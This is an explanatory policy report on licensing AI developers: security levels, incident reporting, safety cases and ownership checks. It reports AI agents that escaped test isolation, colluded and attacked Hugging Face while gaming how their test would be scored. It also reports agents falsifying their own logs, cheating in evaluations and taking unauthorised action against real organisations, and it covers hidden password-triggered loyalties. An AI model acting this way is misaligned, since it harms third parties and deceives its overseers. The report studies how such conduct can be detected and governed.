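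Either rule requires a way to tell how much of the research AI is doing. The office of Rep. George Whitesides says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own. The bill is a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

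A first-tier licence should probably let a developer sell access to its model but forbid it to publish the weights. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone with enough chips can run the model, remove its safeguards and build on it. Unvetted developers could then start from a near-frontier model, which would defeat the purpose of vetting.

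A licensee might also copy the project's models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, a method called distillation. This can transfer much of a model's ability with a fraction of the original compute, so 10^27 FLOP would yield more capability than the ceiling was meant to allow. American lawmakers already treat distillation as a security problem. In July 2026, the office of Sen. Adam Schiff announced a bipartisan bill that would help AI developers share information about distillation attacks by foreign adversaries.

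The project might still want to permit some distillation to help licensees catch up. But distillation, like buying a model from the project, could pass on hidden flaws and make a licensee a poor independent check. It should require the consent of both the project, which owns the models, and the licensing body, which has to adjust the ceiling. The project could detect some unauthorised distillation by looking for customers who send unusually large and systematic sets of questions.

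### One licence or a series of approvals

The licensing body could grant all of a developer's permissions at once or require a separate approval at each stage. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal basis in the United States for separate controls on training, on releasing weights and on offering access through the developer's servers. It draws on three older systems. The builder of a nuclear reactor needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. A new medicine goes through laboratory research, clinical trials and a review by the regulator, which continues to monitor it after approval. The aviation authority approves an aircraft's design and separately approves its production.

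With approval in stages, a mistake at one stage need not carry over to the next. The regulator also learns about the product as it develops, which Mark and Scher think would reduce surprises after release. They would have developers make the safety case for release before training begins. That could keep a company from spending billions on a model it could never sell, and the regulator from having to refuse a product that was already finished and paid for.

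Unlike a reactor, which cannot melt down before it is fuelled, a model may become dangerous halfway through training. The approvals would therefore have to provide for tests during the run and the power to stop it.

An invented timetable for one of the four licensees shows how this could work. In January 2035, the licensing body approves the developer's plan for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors test the unfinished model after 10^26 FLOP and again at the halfway point. When training ends in May, they compare the model with the reference model. The developer's staff may then use the new model in a closed data centre for three months, though not to automate AI research. From September, 200 vetted customers get access through the company's servers, and public sales begin in January 2036.

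The main drawback is delay. The process takes a year, and with *g* = 3, the compute needed to build an equally good model falls by two-thirds in that time. Mark and Scher worry that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and see the limits on how agencies make rules as the largest obstacle to this type of regulation. They also advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and from when. Otherwise, a company with permission to train might argue in court that it had acquired a right to sell.

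A single licence would avoid most of these delays and might be enough for a developer that made only small changes to an approved model. The case for stages is much stronger for a licensee's first near-frontier model, because the licensing body would have no experience of that developer's methods.

ControlAI divides its proposed licences by activity. Anyone training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP would need a training licence and a plan for reducing risks and shutting down a system that proved unacceptable. Data centres and cloud companies with more than 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. Developers building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

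The compute licence has a low threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second, which about 100 H100 chips, costing roughly $3 million in 2025, can reach. Those chips would have to run at full speed for more than three years to perform the 10^25 operations at which a training run needs a licence. A regulator would therefore know about most data centres long before they could be used for such a run. ControlAI's bans would apply even below the thresholds, and a regulator could revoke licences, delete models and pursue criminal charges. But the licences don't treat internal use as a separate stage, apart from the ban on AI improving AI.

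### Chips that need a licence to run

Inspectors might miss a violation or arrive too late to stop it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a stricter method called offline licensing, in which an AI chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. The licence could be a short digital file with a signature that only the licensing body can produce. The chip would check the signature, count its operations and stop when it had used up its allowance. A counter that can only go up would keep the owner from loading the same licence twice. The chip would not need a constant internet connection, and the licensing body could stop a developer by not renewing the licence.

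For a run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100-class chips, each chip would need an allowance of 10^22 operations. The chip could count these operations but not necessarily identify their purpose, so a licensee could claim to be serving customers while training a second model. O'Gara and colleagues discuss other mechanisms that might help, such as reports on the type of work a chip is doing and encrypted connections that limit how many chips can work together.

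The paper grew out of a workshop in August 2024 and presents all this as a research programme rather than a finished product. The chips would have to protect the owner's private data and resist tampering, perhaps by governments with physical access to them. Different chip designs would need different solutions, and manufacturers take a long time to put new features into production. Millions of older chips would lack the mechanism, so inspectors would still have to account for them.

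Control of the signing key is also a political problem, because whoever held it could shut down any licensee, and perhaps much of a country's AI industry. Finke's analysis assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, and governments would probably insist that this remain true. The key could be split so that a licence needed signatures from, for example, both American and Chinese officials. But either government could then block renewals during an unrelated dispute, so a split key would need a fallback, such as a short automatic extension for licensees that had passed their last inspection.

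### The American bills of late 2026

The United States has begun to consider such powers at home. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government has also acted without a licensing law. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities.

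Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reported. It would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify the models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also introduce civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections. A third bill, the revised FRONTIER Act,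 would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act also includes a speed limit, which the three definitions of near-frontier leave out. CAISI could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or the resources companies put into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. For a first tier, a speed limit would be useful alongside a ceiling, because a licensee that jumped from far below the reference model to just under it in one step would give inspectors little time to understand the new system.

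None of the three bills is law. They would regulate models one at a time and, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would not limit how many developers may seek approval, so they would not create a first tier. They could serve as the domestic part of an international scheme, since a licensing body would need national governments to enforce its decisions on companies.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. With *g* = 3, by the end of those 18 months a fixed compute ceiling would allow models that would have needed five times that much compute when the law passed.

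## Checking an applicant's security and safety record

A ceiling on capability does little good if someone steals the finished model, because the licence does not bind a thief. So the licensing body would have to check how well each applicant protects its weights. It would also have to decide whether to trust the applicant with a dangerous model, which is harder because by 2035 none of the eleven applicants in the invented example would have worked at the frontier for five years.

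### RAND's five levels

The security scale in that example comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. Each level of the scale is based on which attackers a developer could probably keep out, and includes all the protections of the levels below it.

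| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
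| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

SL4 should stop the kind of operation that the most capable states can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to withstand the operations those states reserve for the handful of targets they want most. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

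RAND says its lists of protections are a guide and not a complete standard. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but not on the two highest. Some believed SL3 protections would be enough to stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Two competent inspectors could therefore assign different levels to the same data centre.

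The 2024 scale covers only the weights. A thief who learned a licensee's training methods could use them to build a similar model. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because an employee can explain some of them in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for this kind of knowledge.

RAND also mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign government working in secret. It warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. The government that owns a national laboratory may be the most likely to misuse its weights, and protection against foreign spies would not prevent that. Other member states would want their own inspectors on the site.

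Several groups have begun work on the highest security level. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* starts to turn it into requirements for AI data centres. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force building prototypes and a laboratory developing highly secure computing clusters. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach it, partly because AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources.

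Outsiders cannot easily tell which level the leading companies meet in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine of them, does not assess their investment in protecting weights because they rarely disclose it. When OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability, it said it had scaled up its security controls accordingly, but nobody can place those controls on RAND's scale without seeing them. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. A developer that allowed this would not meet even SL2.

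### What an inspector would ask for

RAND wrote its lists for developers' security teams, but a licensing body could use them to inspect applicants. The inspectors would first ask where every copy of the weights is kept, including copies used for training, research, internal work or public sale, and copies on customers' own machines. They would then search the network for copies the applicant had not listed, because one forgotten copy on a badly protected server would make the other defences pointless.

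They would then ask who can access each copy. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless very few people have access, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical. An applicant that gave hundreds of people access would have to show that those people could use the model only through software that prevents copying.

The inspectors would also need to attack the system. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for an elite outside team with a large budget and access to the designs and code, and some members should pose as disloyal employees. At SL4, testers also try to extract the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. The testers could do this safely by planting a meaningless file as large as the weights and trying to steal that.

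Inspectors can calculate how much some protections would slow a thief. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a hardware limit on outgoing data makes them slow to steal. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 1 megabyte per second. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, and customers would notice that the service had stopped. A thief who hid the theft in 1% of the traffic would need more than six years. The inspectors would have to confirm that nobody could get around the limit, for example by carrying a disk out of the building. Some of RAND's experts called these limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little and would severely hamper legitimate work.

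RAND's security levels concern theft by people and organisations. An inspector in 2035 would also have to treat the applicant's own model as a possible attacker, since AI agents have already broken out of test environments. Inspectors face the same risk when they test a model. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its test security and says there is more to do. A licensing body that tested near-frontier models would therefore have to meet the same security standard as its applicants.

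### Why the required level keeps rising

AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a weakly defended range called The Last Ones. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI has since built harder ranges, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for Zero Energy, the hardest so far. This range has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in.

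AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a test network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt to break in. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

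The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A developer at SL3 would have people and software looking for intruders. The model's abilities were also limited in other tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study by the security company Irregular, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

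Even so, the result affects what each security level requires. RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop, and chose the protections by asking experts what those attackers could do in 2024. If a criminal can now pay a few hundred dollars for work that once took a skilled team, a developer that has kept all its SL3 protections in place may stop only the attackers in SL2.

How fast this happens depends partly on who has the models. In July 2026, AISI found that the best models with published weights were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that they might not repeat the closed models' most recent jumps in ability. A monopoly should lengthen the delay, but it would not stop a government from stealing a model or training one in secret.

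An annual inspection might be too slow. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length is measured by how long an expert would need. At the same rate, it would grow almost sixfold between annual inspections.

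The licensing body could instead repeat its attack whenever a much stronger model appeared. The project would have the best model for this, so the licensing body might borrow it, switch off the safeguards and have it attack a copy of the applicant's network. The licensing body's own staff would have to run the test and keep the results, or the project would learn where its future competitors were weakest. Applicants should also be able to use the model beforehand to find and fix their own flaws.

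### How strict to be

Requiring SL5 might leave no applicant qualified, and the monopoly would then continue even if the member states had voted to end it. Accepting SL3 would leave licensees vulnerable to ordinary operations by state agencies. A government that stole the weights could run the model cheaply. In 2024, RAND put the cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

Licensees should protect their weights as well as the project protects the older model that the licensing body uses as its reference. A licensee's model could be as capable as that one, so a thief would gain about as much from stealing either. If the project kept the older model at SL4, requiring SL5 from licensees would mostly protect the monopoly. But if licensees needed only SL4 while the project used SL5, spies would target the licensees, and each new licence would add another target.

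If the licensing body settled on SL4, with some SL5 protections to follow, few organisations could afford to comply, and those that could would need a long time. RAND warns that some measures may need years to put in place and advises developers in a hurry to begin the slowest ones early. An applicant hoping for a licence in 2035 might have to start redesigning its data centres in 2031. The licensing body would therefore have to publish its security standard soon after the treaty took effect. Otherwise, only developers that had guessed the standard correctly would be ready.

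A strict standard also favours applicants with government connections. A company that gets help from an intelligence agency may be better protected against foreign spies but less independent of its own government. The project could help more applicants meet the standard by publishing designs for secure data centres, or several applicants could share one certified site with separate locked areas. Sharing a site would cut costs, but a single break-in might expose all of them.

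Licensing in stages is another way to admit more applicants. SL5 is especially difficult for a model that serves customers, because its weights cannot stay on a completely isolated network, and RAND says that developers need more research before they can serve customers at SL5. A laboratory that used its model only internally would not have this problem, so it could get permission to train and study a near-frontier model years before anyone could safely sell access to one. That might be enough for member states that mainly want an independent check on the project, but few private companies would apply, since they would have nothing to sell.

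### A record that stops in 2030

Inspectors can visit an applicant's data centre, but they can't check its recent frontier work because the monopoly barred applicants from doing any. Requiring a recent record would therefore exclude everyone. In the invented example, a company applying in 2035 last worked at the frontier five years earlier. Many of the people responsible for that work have since left, and the training methods have changed. A new national laboratory may have no experience at all.

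The licensing body could start with an existing rating. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine AI companies using evidence on 37 indicators, such as outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

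These grades would make a poor entry requirement. A pass mark of B would exclude every company, and a lower one would have little to do with whether a developer could contain a near-frontier model. The institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume companies' official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire, and reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator.

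A company can therefore score badly on the index because it is careless or because it publishes little. This matters in an international scheme because companies in some countries deal with their regulators privately. The institute gave its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, but it still attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment. A licensing body could use the index to decide what to ask an applicant, then demand documents the institute never saw.

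When the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, OpenAI led the risk assessment category, with credit for its broad range of tests and its use of outside testers. One of OpenAI's tests went badly wrong five weeks later.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

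This does not prove that the experts had graded OpenAI too generously. Running many dangerous tests creates more chances for an accident, and a company that never tests for hacking ability will not have this kind of accident until after release. The behaviour was also not unique to OpenAI's models. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations in 2026, and it has investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack during one of them.

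METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced the kind of evidence a licensing body would want. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, the second time to provide fuller data after METR pointed out gaps.

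But OpenAI set the review's period and questions, which left out earlier incidents during training, a later breach of its own systems and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published review, apart from a general account of the terms. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise in the review, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

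METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It was also concerned that a harsh review might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR says this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings. A licensing body that could order an investigation would not face this pressure, because it would not need an invitation.

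The records were not fully reliable. The agents had looked for ways to alter the logs of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

According to The Decoder, METR has since suggested that a fuller investigation should establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether a particular part of their training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedy would work. That could take weeks or months. A licence could require developers to admit investigators for this work and let the licensing body decide what to redact. The body would still have to withhold some details, because a full account of an attack could help others repeat it.

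### Incidents that nobody has to report

Applicants will also differ in how much they have disclosed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI told European regulators about the July incident but not about one in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords and other credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

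The law may not have required it to. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Property seems to mean physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count. The European Commission's broader reading includes serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. It is also unclear how far the rule applies to models that a company uses only internally.

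California's law has a different gap. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft causes death or injury. An applicant could therefore state truthfully that it had never had an incident reportable under California law, even if a foreign government had stolen its best model.

LawAI, a legal research group, wants California to list events that developers must report even if no one is harmed, such as a theft of unreleased weights or a model getting around its developer's controls. Developers would also report near misses, maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and keep the evidence for five years. For the EU, LawAI suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report, as aviation regulators do.

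A licensing body could adopt most of this, but the duty to report would have to start with the treaty in 2030. If it started with the first applications in 2035, the body would have no records to review. Any developer that might later apply could register, report incidents with its weaker models and receive credit for doing so promptly. Incidents it reported and repaired would not count against it, but concealing one could disqualify it. This protection should lapse if the same failure kept happening, since a developer could otherwise avoid the consequences by reporting it each time.

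Somebody might also stage an incident, for example by provoking an applicant's model into misbehaving in public. To tell sabotage from negligence, investigators would need logs that neither the developer nor its models could change. RAND's list includes hardware protection for the logs that track access to the weights from SL4 up. The licensing body could also have a copy of all the important logs sent outside the company as the system writes them.

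### What a clean record proves

Even an honest record may contain too little evidence. Suppose an applicant has made 20 independent runs without a serious incident. If the chance of an incident is *p* per run, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^20, which is about 5% when *p* is 14%. So at 95% confidence, the 20 clean runs rule out only rates above about 14%, or one incident in seven runs.

For *n* clean runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so the applicant would need about 300 of them to bring it down to 1%. This assumes the runs resemble those the licence would allow.

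Full-scale training runs take too long to provide that many. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes four months on 100,000 H100 chips, so 20 in a row would take nearly seven years and 300 would take a century. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes little more than a day, so a developer could complete 300 in about a year, but the resulting models would be much weaker.

The developer could instead count each task a finished model carries out and collect 300 clean runs in an afternoon, but those runs would not be independent, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also shared what they had learned, so a discovery by one could change the behaviour of hundreds. Treating the agents as 1,200 separate trials would have greatly overstated the evidence.

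By the same arithmetic, a licensing body that only counts incidents can penalize a developer for honest reporting. Suppose one developer reports a single serious incident in 500 comparable runs, and another reports none in 20. At 95% confidence, the first developer's true rate is below 1%, while the second's could be as high as 14%. The first developer has therefore given much better evidence of safety, despite its reported incident. The licensing body would have to ask how many runs each record covers and how hard each developer looked for incidents.

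### Trial runs and safety cases

A developer's record with weaker models is some evidence of its habits, such as whether it repairs known flaws and reports bad news, but much weaker evidence of how its next model will behave. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but the next model AISI tested succeeded on every run that finished. A developer with years of experience containing models like GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no practice containing the later model.

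Supervised trials could fill part of the gap. In a hypothetical version, an applicant trains models with 10^25, then 10^26, then 3 × 10^26 FLOP at a site that inspectors control, and moves up only after passing each stage. The inspectors plant problems, such as a model trained to hide a skill, an altered log or a fake order from a senior manager to skip a safety check. They then check whether the staff notice each problem, stop work and report it. In a related exercise, AISI used a game to evaluate ten methods for catching models that deliberately underperform.

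Planted problems are useful because inspectors can create as many as they need. If the staff caught all of 60, the inspectors could say with 95% confidence that the staff would miss no more than about 5% of similar problems. But employees who know that a licence is at stake will be unusually alert, and real problems may look nothing like the planted ones. Inspectors should therefore continue some of these drills, unannounced, after the licence is granted.

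The safety case has to cover the step from the last trial model to the full 10^27 FLOP. The developer argues from what is known about the model and its safeguards, so the case does not depend on a long record. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it cannot carry out cyberattacks. No honest developer could argue that for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer would instead have to show that its safeguards and containment would work on a model that could do harm.

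An applicant's safety case might rest on three safeguards: a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a second AI that monitors the model, and a limit on outgoing data. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If the same trick defeats all three, they fail together one time in ten. The developer would have to justify its claim that the failures are unrelated, and the licensing body should pay a separate team to look for a trick that defeats all three. Engineers from the international project would be well qualified to join that team, but they should not vote on the application.

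A safety case also depends on the developer continuing to do what the case describes. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The licensing body could write the important promises into the licence, so that a developer that broke them would lose its permission to train. The body would also need to know who at the company can overrule the safety staff. According to the institute, OpenAI's leadership can override the group that advises it on safety.

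## Checking who owns and governs an applicant

An applicant with guarded data centres and careful engineers can still be dangerous, because the people who control it can change what the engineers do. A new owner could dismiss the safety staff, a chief executive could order them to skip a test, or a government could take over the laboratory in a crisis. Security inspections mostly cover people who should not have access to the weights, but whoever controls the applicant would have access. A safety case describes how the present managers intend to behave, and they may soon be replaced.

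Suppose one of the four licensees in the invented example passes every inspection in 2035. Two years later, an investor quietly buys enough votes to replace the board, and the new directors have the model adapted for an intelligence service. Nobody has stolen anything, and the data centre still meets SL4. To prevent this, the licensing body would have to know from the start who could take control, and be told of any change before it took effect.

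### What to ask

These questions are an invented starting point for companies and national laboratories alike:

1. Which people, companies or governments control the votes, directly or through others?
2. Who can appoint and remove the directors and the chief executive, and how quickly?
3. What can foreign owners, lenders and suppliers demand?
4. Can employees report a danger to the licensing body without losing their jobs or going to prison?
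5. Who chooses and pays the auditors, and who sees their reports?
6. Who can change a model's training, and how would anyone find out that it was secretly loyal to one person or group?

A list of shareholders does not always show who controls the votes. If a family owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of another, which owns 51% of the developer, the family can outvote everyone else with only about 13% of the money at stake (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). The applicant would have to trace each large stake back to a person or a government. A lender may have more influence than any shareholder if the developer needs another loan to pay for its chips.

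An owner's nationality is a poor test in an international scheme, because every owner is foreign to some member state. Owners that nobody can identify, governments outside the treaty, and investors with large stakes in two licensees are more worrying. Shared investors are a concern because member states want licensees partly to expose each other's mistakes.

The whistleblower measures that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes for a government-run project would also suit a licensee. Engineers could raise safety objections anonymously through a representative, and somebody would have to resolve each objection rather than just record it. The law would protect employees who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. One existing American law instead requires a "substantial and specific danger", which an engineer who has noticed a model behaving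 oddly may be unable to show. Member states would also have to promise not to prosecute people who took such concerns to the licensing body, since a national laboratory's employees might break secrecy laws by doing so.

A model's secret loyalties are the hardest to check. Testers could ask the model to do the same improper favour for a thousand different people, including the chief executive and the head of government, and see whether it treats anyone differently. This would miss a loyalty that appeared only after a password. Four words chosen at random from a list of 10,000 make 10^16 possible passwords, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years. The licensing body would therefore have to examine the training as well. It could require two people from different teams to approve every change to the training data, and keep logs that neither could alter. It could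 also plant a hidden loyalty in a small model and see whether the applicant's auditors found it.

### Companies and national laboratories

The answers will depend partly on the kind of organisation applying. Some governments own a laboratory but hire a contractor to run it, and these laboratories are a third kind of applicant. The table is a rough judgement about typical cases.

| | Private company | State-run laboratory | State-owned, contractor-run laboratory |
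|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | High, because sales pay for the chips | Low, though it competes for public money | Moderate, because the contractor wants its contract renewed |
| Military use | Can refuse, unless the law compels it | May be part of its job | The government decides, but the contractor can object |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets | State secrets | Both |
| Accountability | To directors, shareholders and courts | To ministers, and to parliament in some countries | The government can replace the contractor, but each can blame the other |
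| Foreign inspectors | Likely to accept them if the licence is valuable enough | Likely to resist them, especially near military work | The contractor needs the government's permission |

Commercial pressure can conflict with the terms of a licence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that its core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A first-tier licence would probably forbid or tightly limit using AI in this way. A company with the same plan would have a strong motive to test the limits of its licence, even if its managers were sincere about safety.

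A state-run laboratory has less reason to hurry a product to market, but the government that owns it may also be its main customer and its regulator. If that government wanted a model for surveillance or weapons, nobody inside the laboratory could easily refuse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes giving a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. It also proposes a special internal audit, in addition to the usual government oversight, and keeping the team that measures risks separate from the people who manage them. These measures would help in a country whose courts could enforce the board's decisions against the government. Elsewhere, the licensing body would have to rely more on its own inspectors.

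Private ownership does not prevent government control, either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* says that the US president may be able to use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts and to control who gets computing resources, although lawyers disagree about how far this power goes. Governments can also punish a company that refuses to cooperate. According to the timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. A licensing body should therefore ask each applicant which laws its government could use to take control, and whether the applicant could tell inspectors if that happened.

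The US government owns Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs, but has long hired contractors to run it. The University of California ran it alone until 2006, and two consortia have run it since. A government can replace such a contractor without moving the equipment or dismissing the scientists, whereas it can be hard to replace a private company's managers without its owners' consent.

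But a contractor that fears losing its contract may hide an accident, and one that also sells AI could use the laboratory's methods in its own business. An AI laboratory of this kind would therefore need one licence that binds both the government and the contractor. The contract should let the contractor refuse an order that would break the licence, report it to the licensing body and still be paid. It should not offer bonuses for finishing a model early.

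Foreign inspection may be the biggest obstacle to licensing any state laboratory. A government is unlikely to let Chinese or American officials walk around a site where it also designs weapons. It could put the licensed work in a separate building with its own staff and computers, but inspectors would then need to confirm that nobody was taking the model to the rest of the site.

### Anthropic as a test case

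Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed a good deal about who controls it when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

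Anthropic has five classes of shares, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust and seven co-founders hold the most important powers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how board seats are divided, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the founders' control would end.

| Shares | Holder | Power | What can end or change it |
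|---|---|---|---|
| Class T, one share | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No expiry date |
| Class F, one share | The founders' holding company | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days |
| Class A | The public, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Has the whole general vote once Class F ends |
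| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters | Disappears if the holder joins a competitor |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |

Much of this would pass. When Anthropic (2026) announced the economist Ben Bernanke's appointment to the trust, it said the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, but neither can use those shares to elect directors. The public can also read the rules. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, urged Anthropic to publish the agreement that governs the trust. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo,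 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the documents the company filed later that month.

It is less clear how much the trust could do in an emergency. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, credited it with the power to block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They mainly choose directors and give advice. According to loops, the company must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the directors it chose can step in.

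Those directors may not have a majority when the board votes. In early October, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, leaving three directors on each side. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. A licensing body could require the trust to fill an empty seat within, say, 60 days, and bar the chief executive from breaking ties on safety questions.

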